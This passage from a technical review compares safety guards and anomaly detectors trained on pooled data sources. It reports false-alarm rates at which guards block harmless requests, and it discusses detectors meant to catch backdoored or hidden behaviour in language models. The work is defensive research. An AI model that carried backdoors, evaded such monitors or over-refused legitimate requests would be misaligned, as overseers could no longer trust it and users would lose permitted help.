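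A second experiment, on D3 alone, suggests that borderline examples are more useful to add to the training data than obvious ones. Models trained to separate safe items from culturally sensitive ones could also recognise items that every group found unsafe, but models trained on the clear cases could not recognise the sensitive ones. The two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

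### Nineteen guards in eight domains

Developers often call a harmfulness classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs a *guard*. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. They collected over 150 policy documents from online platforms, employers, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote text that broke each rule, along with harmless text on the same topic. The table shows the F1 scores of six guards in five of the domains or their subdivisions.

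| Guard | Messaging | EU privacy law | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

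If half the examples in a domain are harmful, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 67, so by that standard many of these scores are poor.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guards specialise by domain, and no guard was best in all eight domains. The specialisation is fairly mild, though, because a single guard, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B), came within 8 points of the best guard in every domain and subdivision. Its lead in some domains may come from a better base model instead of broader training data.

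Some low scores may reflect label conflict more than a lack of ability. Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4% of the examples that broke EU privacy law, but it was trained to apply Meta's policy, which may not count most of them as harmful.

Newer versions of a guard can also get worse in some domains. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, the F1 score rose by 12 points on messaging and fell by 58 on privacy law. Kang and colleagues tested finished products whose base models, policies and training data all changed between versions, so we can't attribute the losses to pooling. A team that adds a new source to its guard's training data should still retest the guard on the old domains.

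### The same case in several formats

Guards must also handle different formats. A request to leak private data may arrive as a single prompt or build up over a conversation, and an AI agent may leak the data through a tool without anyone asking. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and used a language model to write versions of them in other formats. Their training set has five formats: prompts, responses, conversations, records of one agent at work, and records of several agents working together. They used it to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters).

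Besides the usual classification loss, they used a *contrastive loss*, which makes the model represent different versions of one case alike. For example i, it is

loss = −(1/|P|) Σ_p log( exp(zᵢ·z_p/T) / Σ_a exp(zᵢ·z_a/T) )

z is the model's representation of an example, scaled to length 1, and T is a constant set to 0.07. P contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, p runs over P, and a runs over all the examples available for comparison. The loss is small when example i is close to the other versions of its case and far from everything else. Another loss, the *calibration loss*, penalises confidence that exceeds the model's reliability on other versions of the case.

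The tests used formats or policies missing from the training data. ATBench contains agent records from another source. The task in PolicyGuardBench is to decide whether an agent broke a stated policy, and DynaBench uses the same task for other interactions. The table shows F1 scores.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
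| Five formats, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| With contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| With calibration loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| With both | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Ordinary training on the mixture accounts for most of the gain, and the contrastive loss adds another 13 points. The original guard scored low partly because it flagged too few cases. If half the cases in ATBench were unsafe, flagging everything would score about as well as the finished guard, so AUROC would better measure how much the training helped.

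Pham and colleagues also removed one format at a time from the training data. Removing single-agent records lowered the mean by 3.2 points, and removing multi-agent records lowered it by 2.0. Removing prompts, responses or conversations lowered it by only about 0.2 points each. Agent records probably matter most because two of the three tests consist of them. There were also more of them, with 3,992 single-agent records compared to 1,000 prompts and 496 responses, so removing them left the guard with far fewer examples.

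The broader training barely affected the guard's original job, lowering its average F1 on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses by only 0.35 points. PolicyGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard trained to spot policy violations by agents, still did much better in its own domain, scoring 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, but it scored only 7.1 on ATBench. These results support pooling across formats. They provide little evidence about pooling across definitions, because Pham and colleagues generated most of the examples themselves, under one set of instructions.

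### Asking a separate question for each category

One way to resolve conflicting definitions is to turn each label into the answer to a specific question. For the user who only insults a chatbot, the toxicity dataset's label becomes a "yes" to "Does this message contain an insult?", and the label from HaloGuard's policy becomes a "no" to "Does the user ask for help with something harmful?". Both answers are correct, so the labels no longer conflict.

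In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a 3-billion-parameter guard this way. Each training example has an instruction, a yes-or-no question and the content to judge. The researchers converted public datasets into 45 million text examples in this format, then added about 9 million generated or image-based ones. They paired the same content with several questions. For example, a violent threat gets a "yes" to a question about violence and a "no" to questions about categories that its dataset did not mark. This stops the guard from answering "yes" to every question about unpleasant content.

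Many public datasets only label whether a text is harmful in general, and a specific question can't settle a conflict between two such labels. For these datasets, Calvi and colleagues used the instruction to set how strict the classifier should be, with strict wording for jailbreak datasets and lenient wording for datasets about response quality. They also had a language model check the labels and removed every example where it disagreed. This filtering brings the datasets closer to one standard, as the relabelling in *Skywork-Reward-V2* did, but that standard is the language model's. It also probably removes many borderline examples, because the model is most likely to disagree with the labels on those.

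Their ablations test a further step, in which a language model rewrote harmless texts to fit one category of harm but not a closely related one, such as physical violence but not kidnapping. They do not test the questions or the label check separately. The table shows results on categories that differ from those in training.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
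| Public datasets and rewritten texts | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Weighted mix of trained models | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The rewritten texts doubled recall but also increased false alarms. The reported accuracies imply that the guard wrongly answered "yes" to under a tenth of the negatives before this step and about half after it. The model in the last row combines the weights of the two trained models with a small share of a general-purpose model, which reduced false alarms to about an eighth of the negatives. The negatives in this test are harmful texts from a neighbouring category, so these errors matter only to a platform that allows one category and bans the other.

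The same language models wrote the extra training texts and this test set, so part of the gain may come from a shared style. Calvi and colleagues used different language models for their final test, on which the merged guard had an F1 of 91.3. The extra texts also lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0, an ordinary safety benchmark, from 88.5 to 87.1, and merging recovered most of the loss.

### Giving the classifier the policy

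A more general fix is to put the whole policy in the classifier's input. The kissing couple then appears once with a policy that allows kissing and once with a policy that bans it. Because the two inputs differ, the classifier can get both labels right and the 5% limit no longer applies.

A classifier trained under one harm policy can perform poorly under another. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on labels from one policy at a time. After training on the most permissive policy, it called every image safe, so it scored 100% accuracy under that policy and an F1 of 0 under the other four. Training on the strictest policy raised its F1 under that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered its accuracy under the most permissive policy from 47% to 41%.

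Their remedy uses reinforcement learning. The model reads an image and a policy, gives a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label under that policy. The table shows the average over the five policies.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, without safety training | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard, a guard with conventional fine-tuning | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with policies | 45.6 |
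| The same, with edited image pairs | 49.4 |

Reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage that conventional fine-tuning did with the same data, but even the best version beat the untrained model by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance in a test with only about 60 pairs of images. The guard also did not reliably follow the policies. Under the policy that allows everything, it called 46% of the images unsafe. Under the strictest policy, its F1 was 66, lower than the 74 it would have scored by flagging every image.

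These failures resemble those of the reward models that ignored a stated goal when it could be inferred from the prompt. A guard is unlikely to learn to use the policy unless its training data includes the same content under different policies with different labels. Calvi and colleagues' paired questions provide such examples for text, which may be why their guard adapts better. In their final test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons about a written policy before answering, had an even higher F1, 94.1.

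Training a guard model on some policies may not improve its performance on others. When Pham and colleagues added training data from PolicyGuardBench, F1 on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but F1 on the other two benchmarks rose by less than half a point.

Telling a classifier whose judgement to predict gives it even less information than giving it a policy. Saakyan and colleagues trained models on D3, CREHate and DICES-990 together, with a separate output for each of four cultural groups. They also prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano with descriptions of the groups' values. On D3, the only dataset of the three with ratings from all four groups, neither method consistently beat labelling every item unsafe.

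### Blocking harmless requests

A developer could also settle every conflict by labelling a message unsafe whenever any source does. The labels would be consistent, but the guard would block more harmless messages. In D3, this rule would label as unsafe the 11% of items to which only one cultural group objected, and the guard would block them for the other groups too.

Recall doesn't measure how often a guard model blocks harmless content. In Kang and colleagues' test, Granite Guardian (3B) had a recall of 86 or 87 on both finance and online communities, but its F1 score was 90.4 on finance and 70.5 on online communities. If harmful and harmless examples were equally common, these figures imply that it blocked about 4% of the harmless finance examples and 59% of the harmless community posts.

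Astroware distinguishes two kinds of false alarm and collects different data for each. In a *boundary* false alarm, the guard blocks a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how investigators detect arson. In a *baseline* false alarm, it blocks an ordinary request that isn't close to any particular rule, perhaps because of an aggressive tone or odd formatting.

The boundary cases are harmless counterparts that a language model wrote for each kind of harmful request, keeping the topic and much of the vocabulary but changing the purpose. The baseline cases come from a single pool of harmless examples that Astroware built for all the harm categories. The pool covers 17 areas, such as programming, health and creative writing, and deliberately includes wording that resembles harmful requests. The 1.26 million training examples are 35% harmful requests, 48% boundary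 cases and 17% baseline cases. Each harmful request and its counterpart are either both in the training data or both in the test data, which avoids one source of the inflated scores that random splits produce.

The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard model blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones across seven English benchmarks. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guards tested. *HALOGUARD 1.0* does not compare versions with and without the shared pool, so the result doesn't show how much the pool helped. Piao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that paired examples help. They edited only the harmful part of an image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, and adding such pairs raised the average score by 3.8 points.

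Harmless examples also have to cover the same languages as the harmful ones. In an early version, Astroware translated only harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Astroware then translated the harmless counterparts.

This did not solve the problem everywhere. In the company's multilingual test, the smaller model blocked 22% of harmless prompts in English, 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian languages. Astroware attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in these languages, but its figures don't fit this explanation well. Harmful examples make up 29% of the Indic training data and 27% of the data for a group of mostly European languages, where the model blocked 16% of harmless prompts. The quality of the translations or the base model's weaker grasp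 of some languages might explain the gap better.

The definition of harm affects measured error rates as well as training. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guards' apparent errors on English benchmarks and judged that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Most of these were requests that the benchmark labeled harmful and the guards classified as safe, such as a request for a joke about men or for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%, but its false-alarm rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.2%, because the benchmark's labels were right for nearly all the false alarms.

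The corrected figures are biased in the guard's favor. Astroware judged the labels by the policy it had used to train the guard, so some of the labels it counted as wrong may be correct under the benchmark's own definition. It also reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so it would have missed any harmful prompt that both had labeled safe. The correction could therefore hardly lower the guard's measured performance.

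## Anomaly detectors trained on several kinds of normal data

Harmfulness classifiers learn from both harmful and harmless examples, so a new source can move the boundary between the two in either direction. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, so adding a new source of normal data widens what it counts as normal. This reduces false alarms on inputs like those in the new source, but it also makes anomalies that resemble them harder to catch.

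### How a second domain hides anomalies

Suppose a detector reads one number from each example. Normal values lie around 0 in domain A and around 10 in domain B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A specialist for domain A that flags 1% of normal values accepts anything between −2.6 and 2.6.

A single bell curve fitted to equal amounts of data from both domains has a mean of 5. Its variance is the variance within each domain plus the variance between the domain means, 1 + 5² = 26, so its standard deviation is about 5.1. The detector therefore scores 5 as the most normal value, although it is five within-domain standard deviations from the mean of either domain. If the anomalies cluster around 5, the detector ranks nearly all of them as more normal than the real normal examples, and its AUROC is close to 0. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal values, it accepts everything from −2.3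 to 12.3.

A model with two peaks, one for each domain, fixes this. Its density at 5 is about 130,000 times lower than at 0 or 10. But it still accepts a value of 10 in domain A, which is ten standard deviations from normal there. No model of the pooled values alone can flag it, because 10 is ordinary in domain B. The detector also needs the domain as an input. One way to use it is to subtract the domain's mean before scoring. The value 10 then stays 10 in domain A and becomes 0 in domain B, so a single bell curve around 0 works for both.

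The widening is less severe when a detector uses many measurements. Suppose a second measurement lies around 0 in both domains, with a standard deviation of 1. Pooling leaves its spread unchanged, so a value of 5 still stands out. In general, if k domains have the same covariance, fitting one bell curve to all of them increases the spread in at most k − 1 directions, the ones that separate the domain means. Six domains would affect at most five directions in an activation vector with thousands of entries. Those directions can still matter, because behavior that is normal in one domain but anomalous in another may lie along them.

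### One detector for fifteen products

The best measurements of this effect come from industrial image inspection, not from safety data on language models. A standard benchmark, MVTec-AD, contains photographs of ten kinds of object, such as screws and pills, and five textures, such as leather. Detectors train on 3,629 images of flawless items and must then recognise damaged ones.

Researchers traditionally trained a separate model for each category, so a factory with hundreds of products would need hundreds of models. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) instead trained one model on all 15 categories, without category labels. The paper tested several existing detectors this way, along with its own, UniAD. The table shows the mean AUROC over the categories, in percent.

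| Detector | One model per category | One model for all 15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | 96.1 | 77.5 | −18.6 |
| PaDiM | 95.5 | 84.2 | −11.3 |
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 88.1 | −9.9 |
| MKD | 87.8 | 81.9 | −5.9 |
| UniAD | 96.6 | 96.5 | −0.1 |

PaDiM fits bell curves to image features, so it is the closest real counterpart to the example above. Pooling lowered its AUROC from 85.8 to 56.9 on screws but barely changed it on leather (100 to 99.9). Some of the losses in the table may come from differences in tuning. You et al. took nearly all the other detectors' scores for separate training from earlier papers, where the methods had been tuned for that setting, but ran the pooled versions themselves with public code.

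Many anomaly detectors are *reconstruction networks*. They learn to reproduce the features of normal images, and the size of the error on a new image is its anomaly score. The network should fail to reproduce damage because it has never seen any. You et al. argue that pooling makes the network more likely to learn an "identical shortcut", which is to copy its input. In a one-layer network, the output is y = xW + b. Training pushes y towards x, so the network can learn to make W the identity matrix and b zero. It then reproduces every input perfectly, including images of damage.

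A two-dimensional example shows why more categories make copying more likely. Suppose the normal features of category A lie along the first axis and those of category B along the second. A layer trained only on A has to reproduce the first entry and can set the second to zero. Given the anomaly (1, 3), it returns (1, 0), an error of 3. A layer trained on both categories has to reproduce both axes, so W must be the identity. It returns (1, 3) unchanged, so the error is 0 even though nothing like the anomaly appeared in training.

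Training curves fit this account. When You et al. trained a simple network on all the categories together, its error on normal images kept falling, but its detection of anomalies peaked and then dropped sharply. When they trained the same kind of network on one category at a time, detection kept improving as the error fell. A team that watched only the training loss would therefore think the pooled network was better.

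UniAD makes copying harder in three ways. It adds learned vectors to every decoder layer, which tie the reconstruction to patterns from the normal training images. It hides each image patch and its neighbors from the part of the network that would otherwise copy them. It also adds noise to the features, so the network has to restore the original instead of repeating its input. With none of the three, the pooled AUROC was 69.5. Adding only a learned vector in the first decoder layer raised it to 87.6, and the full design reached 96.5.

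Pooling barely changed UniAD's average AUROC, but it had larger effects on some individual categories. It raised AUROC on pills from 88.3 to 93.7 and lowered it on screws from 91.9 to 87.5, so a screw manufacturer would have done better with a detector trained only on screws.

### Subtracting the context

After UniAD, pooled detectors still scored lower than separate ones. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier systems on MVTec-AD and on VisA, which has 12 categories of more complex products. Excluding the first version of the paper's own system, the best pooled detectors scored 98.6 on MVTec-AD and 95.5 on VisA, while the best separate ones scored 99.6 and 98.8. Dinomaly2 closes the gap on both datasets. The table compares it with RD4AD, an earlier reconstruction method.

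| Detector | MVTec-AD, one model per category | MVTec-AD, one for all | VisA, one model per category | VisA, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 98.5 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Dinomaly2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

These scores are so close to 100 that they leave little room for a difference. Still, RD4AD lost about four points on the same data, so these datasets can show harm from pooling.

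One component of Dinomaly2, *context-aware recentering*, addresses the problem of the value 10 in domain A. Guo and colleagues give the example of a vehicle, which is normal on a highway but not on a pedestrian walkway. A network trained on both scenes may learn to reconstruct vehicles anywhere. Dinomaly2 starts from a pretrained vision network that produces a vector fᵢ for each patch of the image and one vector c, the class token, that summarises the whole image. Recentering subtracts the summary from every patch:

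f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − c

The rest of the system learns to reconstruct these differences, so the same vehicle produces different inputs on a highway and on a walkway. This resembles subtracting the domain's mean, except that the context comes from the image itself, so no domain label is needed. It should work best when the anomaly leaves the context recognisable. A scratch on a screw hardly changes the summary of the image, but an anomaly that altered the whole image could shift the summary along with the patches.

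Recentering accounts for only a small part of Dinomaly2's success. Adding it to the other four new components raised the AUROC from 98.2 to 98.9 on VisA and from 99.6 to 99.7 on MVTec-AD. With none of the five components, the system scored 96.2 on VisA and 98.7 on MVTec-AD, slightly above the best earlier pooled detectors. Much of its performance probably comes from the pretrained vision network. Guo and colleagues tried many such networks and found that a network's accuracy at ordinary image classification predicted its performance at anomaly detection well (R² = 0.91).

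All these scores are averages of AUROCs computed within each category. When Guo and colleagues scored the test images of all categories together, Dinomaly2 fell from 99.8 to 98.9 on MVTec-AD and from 99.2 to 97.8 on VisA. RD4AD fell much further on MVTec-AD, from 94.6 to 85.0. The scores run higher for some categories than for others, as in the earlier example of a lie detector with shifted scores. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) had already reported a noticeable drop for earlier pooled detectors on mixed categories.

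Other work from 2025 is less optimistic about pooling. Gao (2025), in *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt*, reports that most methods still lose a lot of performance when they move from separate to pooled training. Gao addresses this by giving the network a normal reference image alongside the image under inspection, which is another way to supply the context. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering*, observe that reconstructions often retain the anomalies they should remove. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) argues that adding noise, as UniAD and the first Dinomaly do, has limited effect against copying on complex medical and industrial datasets.

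Each of these papers proposes a competing method, so its authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier methods. But Dinomaly2 itself does worse on harder datasets, with an AUROC of 91.6 on 30 products photographed from five angles and 86.7 on medical scans. Without scores for separate models on the same images, we can't tell how much of this shortfall comes from pooling.

### Pooling examples of abnormality

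*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds abnormal examples to the training data. The detector learns to distinguish normal data from varied outliers, which need not include the anomalies it will face in use. Unlike adding a new kind of normal data, adding a new kind of outlier can narrow what the detector accepts.

In the example with domains A and B, suppose the outliers are values spread evenly between −20 and 30. A flexible classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and outlying values learns the score

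p⁺(x) / ( p⁺(x) + q(x) )

where p⁺ is the density of normal values and q the density of outliers. Since q is constant over this range, the score ranks values exactly as p⁺ does. The classifier therefore rejects a value of 5, as the two-peak model did, without anyone having to specify the number of peaks. If all the outliers lay around 20 instead, the classifier could learn only that high values are abnormal, and it would accept 5. Even evenly spread outliers don't help with a value of 10 in domain A, unless the classifier also sees the domain and the outliers include such cases.

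You et al. tested outlier exposure on pooled normal data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and treated five classes as normal and the other five as anomalies. A detector called FCDD had a mean AUROC of 55.8, little better than chance. Training it with 10,000 outlier images from CIFAR-100, a related set, raised this to 78.9. Another detector, UniAD, reached 87.2 without any outliers, so a better model of the normal data helped more than adding outliers did.

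This experiment did not vary how many kinds of outlier it used, so it cannot show how much variety contributed. CIFAR-100 also closely resembles the test images in size and style, and a safety team can't count on having outliers that similar to the attacks it will face. Artificial anomalies may be a poor substitute. CutPaste, which creates them by pasting pieces of an image elsewhere in the same image, lost the most from pooling on MVTec-AD. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that outlier exposure requires someone to anticipate the threats, which anomaly detection was supposed to avoid.

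### Trusted data for language models

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary only how many kinds of trusted data a language-model anomaly detector learns from. The closest comes from Johnston and colleagues, who modified their test of models that answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". They replaced the two names with 16 names of each type, used four of the Alice-like names in the trusted data, and tested on 12 others. On Mistral 7B, detection got worse or did not improve on every task except modular addition. The change broadened the trusted data, but it also meant the detector could no longer succeed by noticing that a prompt lacked the name "Alice". Johnston and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of this cue.

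Several studies compare one broad description of normal data with a more local one. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the activations of six language models processing safe inputs. One baseline uses the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the safe data, which treats the data as a single bell curve.

Their own methods first convert each activation vector into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. They then group the safe examples into clusters and compare each new input with the nearest cluster. The simpler method measures the distance to the cluster's centre, using only the features that are active most often in the safe data. The other learns a small adapter for each cluster and measures how badly that adapter reconstructs the input. The table shows the AUROC for separating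 safe from unsafe inputs.

| Language model | One bell curve | Nearest cluster, distance | Nearest cluster, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 |

The cluster methods usually score higher, but GPT-oss is the only model on which both have a large advantage. They also use different features from the baseline, so their advantage may not come from the clusters. A single bell curve does surprisingly well for data as varied as safe prompts, perhaps because pooling widens it in only a few of the thousands of directions. A linear probe trained with unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so training without them lowers scores far more than using one curve instead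 of many clusters.

Choosing the number of clusters involves the same trade-off as choosing between pooling and specialists. For example, splitting 20,000 safe examples into ten clusters leaves 2,000 per cluster, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 4,096 activations. Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe inputs fall mostly into a few of the safe clusters. Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster, using a labelled set of about 1% of the data, brought their methods close to the best achievable performance.

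Two other comparisons gave mostly similar results. Johnston and colleagues used the local outlier factor, which compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data instead of with the overall mean. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.816 to 0.846 on Mistral 7B and from 0.741 to 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that slightly perturbs a model's weights many times and checks whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. The detector was tested on image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the output. Using the best-matching class of trusted images instead of the average over all of them raised the detector's rating, where 1 is a perfect defence, from 0.86 to 0.94 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from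 0.98 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

Ganguly and colleagues deliberately pool about 40,000 safe prompts in equal parts from three datasets of chatbot instructions. Their detector flags text that is far from these prompts according to three text-embedding models. At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval benchmark, it flags 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative.

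However, the safe test prompts come from the same pool as the training data, while the harmful ones come from the benchmark. A harmless social media post might look just as unusual to the detector as an offensive one. This difference in sources could also explain why a detector trained only on English text does about equally well on harmful prompts in more than 14 languages. It less easily explains the result on OR-Bench, which tests whether safety systems wrongly reject harmless prompts. The detector made 75% fewer of these errors than traditional methods. But Ganguly and colleagues do not compare training on the pool with training on any one of its three sources, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

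Trusted data can also be too narrow. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob tests, fits its detector to easy questions and tests it on hard ones, because people may only be able to vouch for a model's answers to the easy ones. As a result, even hard questions that the model answers normally differ from the trusted data. AUROC does not reveal this problem because all the test questions are hard, but a threshold set on easy questions could cause many false alarms. Adding trusted examples of harder questions would reduce these false alarms.

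Broader trusted data are also harder to vet. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger they were trying to detect. A reconstruction network, however, might learn to reproduce the contaminated examples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adapts reconstruction to language models in a way that should avoid the copying problem. It trains a second language model to produce the same activations as the suspect model on harmless text, and treats large differences on a new prompt as signs of hidden behaviour. The second model receives only the text, so it cannot copy the activations it has to match. More varied harmless text might therefore reduce false alarms without hiding anomalies, as long as none of it triggers the hidden behaviour.

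Testing that would require changing the variety of the trusted data without changing the amount. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies jailbreak detectors that compare new prompts with a reference set. It redraws the reference set while keeping the test prompts fixed, then replaces selected malicious examples without changing the size of the set. Researchers could apply this design to trusted data by replacing half the examples from one domain with examples from another. To detect the widening, they would need to test on anomalies in the first domain that look normal in the second.

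## Choosing between one detector, weighted training and several detectors

Besides pooling all the data or training a separate detector for each source, a team can pool the data but give some examples more weight, change the training objective, or train several detectors and combine their outputs. These designs differ mainly in the information they require during training and in use.

| Design | Needed in training | Needed in use | Typical failure |
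|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted examples | Labelled examples from the target domain | Nothing | Overfits the target examples |
| Training for the worst domain | The source of each example | Nothing | A source with bad labels dominates |
| Training for stable features | Sources in which misleading cues vary | Nothing | Keeps a cue that all the sources share |
| Detector told the domain | A description of each domain | A description of the current domain | The description says little about the right rule |
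| Routing to specialists | Enough data for each specialist | A way to recognise the domain | Sends unfamiliar inputs to the wrong specialist |
| Specialists with combined alarms | Enough data for each specialist | Nothing | False alarms add up |

### Weighting examples towards a target domain

In the earlier example of estimating an average, adding 450 mismatched scores to 50 target scores and weighting them all equally raised the squared error from 0.020 to 0.034. Weighting each mismatched score about one nineteenth as much as a target score reduces the error to 0.014, which is lower than equal weighting can achieve with any number of added scores. But finding this weight requires knowing the shift.

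Driss and colleagues learn the weights from a set of labelled target examples instead. Every training example starts with a weight of 1, which multiplies its loss. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Train the reward model for a stretch, typically 5% to 10% of a full run.
2. Measure its loss on the target set, and differentiate that loss back through the training steps. The result, the *metagradient*, shows how the target loss would change if each example's weight rose slightly.
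3. Lower the weights of examples that increase the target loss and raise the weights of those that reduce it, without letting any fall below zero.

At the end of a full run, the reward model starts again from scratch but the weights carry over.

In one experiment, the training data were the 155,000 pairs with votes from Arena's visitors, and the target was a set of science, mathematics and coding (STEM) comparisons with more reliable labels. Weighting lowered the loss on new STEM pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about this target. Weighting raised the typical probability given to the preferred answer from about 52% to 57%.

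This comparison gives weighting an advantage, because the weighted model benefited from 6,796 STEM pairs that the unweighted one never used. Driss and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using the same number of STEM pairs. At all four totals tested, loss was lower when they used 250 pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest than when they trained on all of them. A team with a few thousand target examples should probably train on most of them and keep a few hundred for weighting.

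Weighting also made synthetic labels useful, even though Gemini 3 Flash, which produced them, agreed with the human votes on only 68% of pairs. On a test of specialised, expert-level prompts, a mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini labels did best when weighted, but no better than the human labels alone when unweighted.

Learning a separate weight for each example makes it easy to overfit. With the 155,000 votes and a target set of 3,000 expert-level pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss and later ones made it worse. A smaller version computes each weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and the two answers, using a formula with 4,609 parameters. It worked about as well, and the formula also produced useful weights for new examples and for reward models 14 times larger.

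A team can also choose data weights to optimize something other than the training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores would rank chatbots correctly. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.54 without weights, 0.57 with weights chosen for the ordinary loss and 0.63 with weights chosen for the ranking itself. Training the model directly on the ranking gave only 0.33. A safety team could try choosing weights for a smooth approximation of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, though these experiments tested only reward models.

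This does not help choose weights for an unseen domain, because the method needs examples from the target domain. Weights that suit STEM questions may even remove examples that a new domain would need. MORE, the reward-model method described earlier, needs no target examples, but it reduces conflict among the training datasets and does not target domains outside them.

### Training for the worst domain

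*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, each group has a weight that increases during training when that group's loss is high. The groups can be domains, or combinations of a suspected cue and a label. For example, *Not Safe for All* (2026) applies group DRO to a toxicity filter with 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label.

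In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

Group DRO initially helped little. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss of every group falls close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. In recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO raised it to 88.3% on the celebrities and 86.0% on the birds. Average accuracy was one to three points lower than with ordinary training stopped equally early. A linear probe with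 more weights than training examples would need similarly strong regularisation, such as early stopping.

Group DRO can fail when one source has unreliable labels. That source's loss stays high whatever the detector learns, so training keeps giving it more weight and gives less to sources that the detector could still learn from. A team should therefore check the labels before using group DRO.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the training data and mixtures of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' losses. If a misleading cue helps in every training domain, no weighting of those domains will remove it.

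### Training for stable features

Arjovsky and colleagues propose *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, to remove such cues when their strength varies between domains. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Their practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

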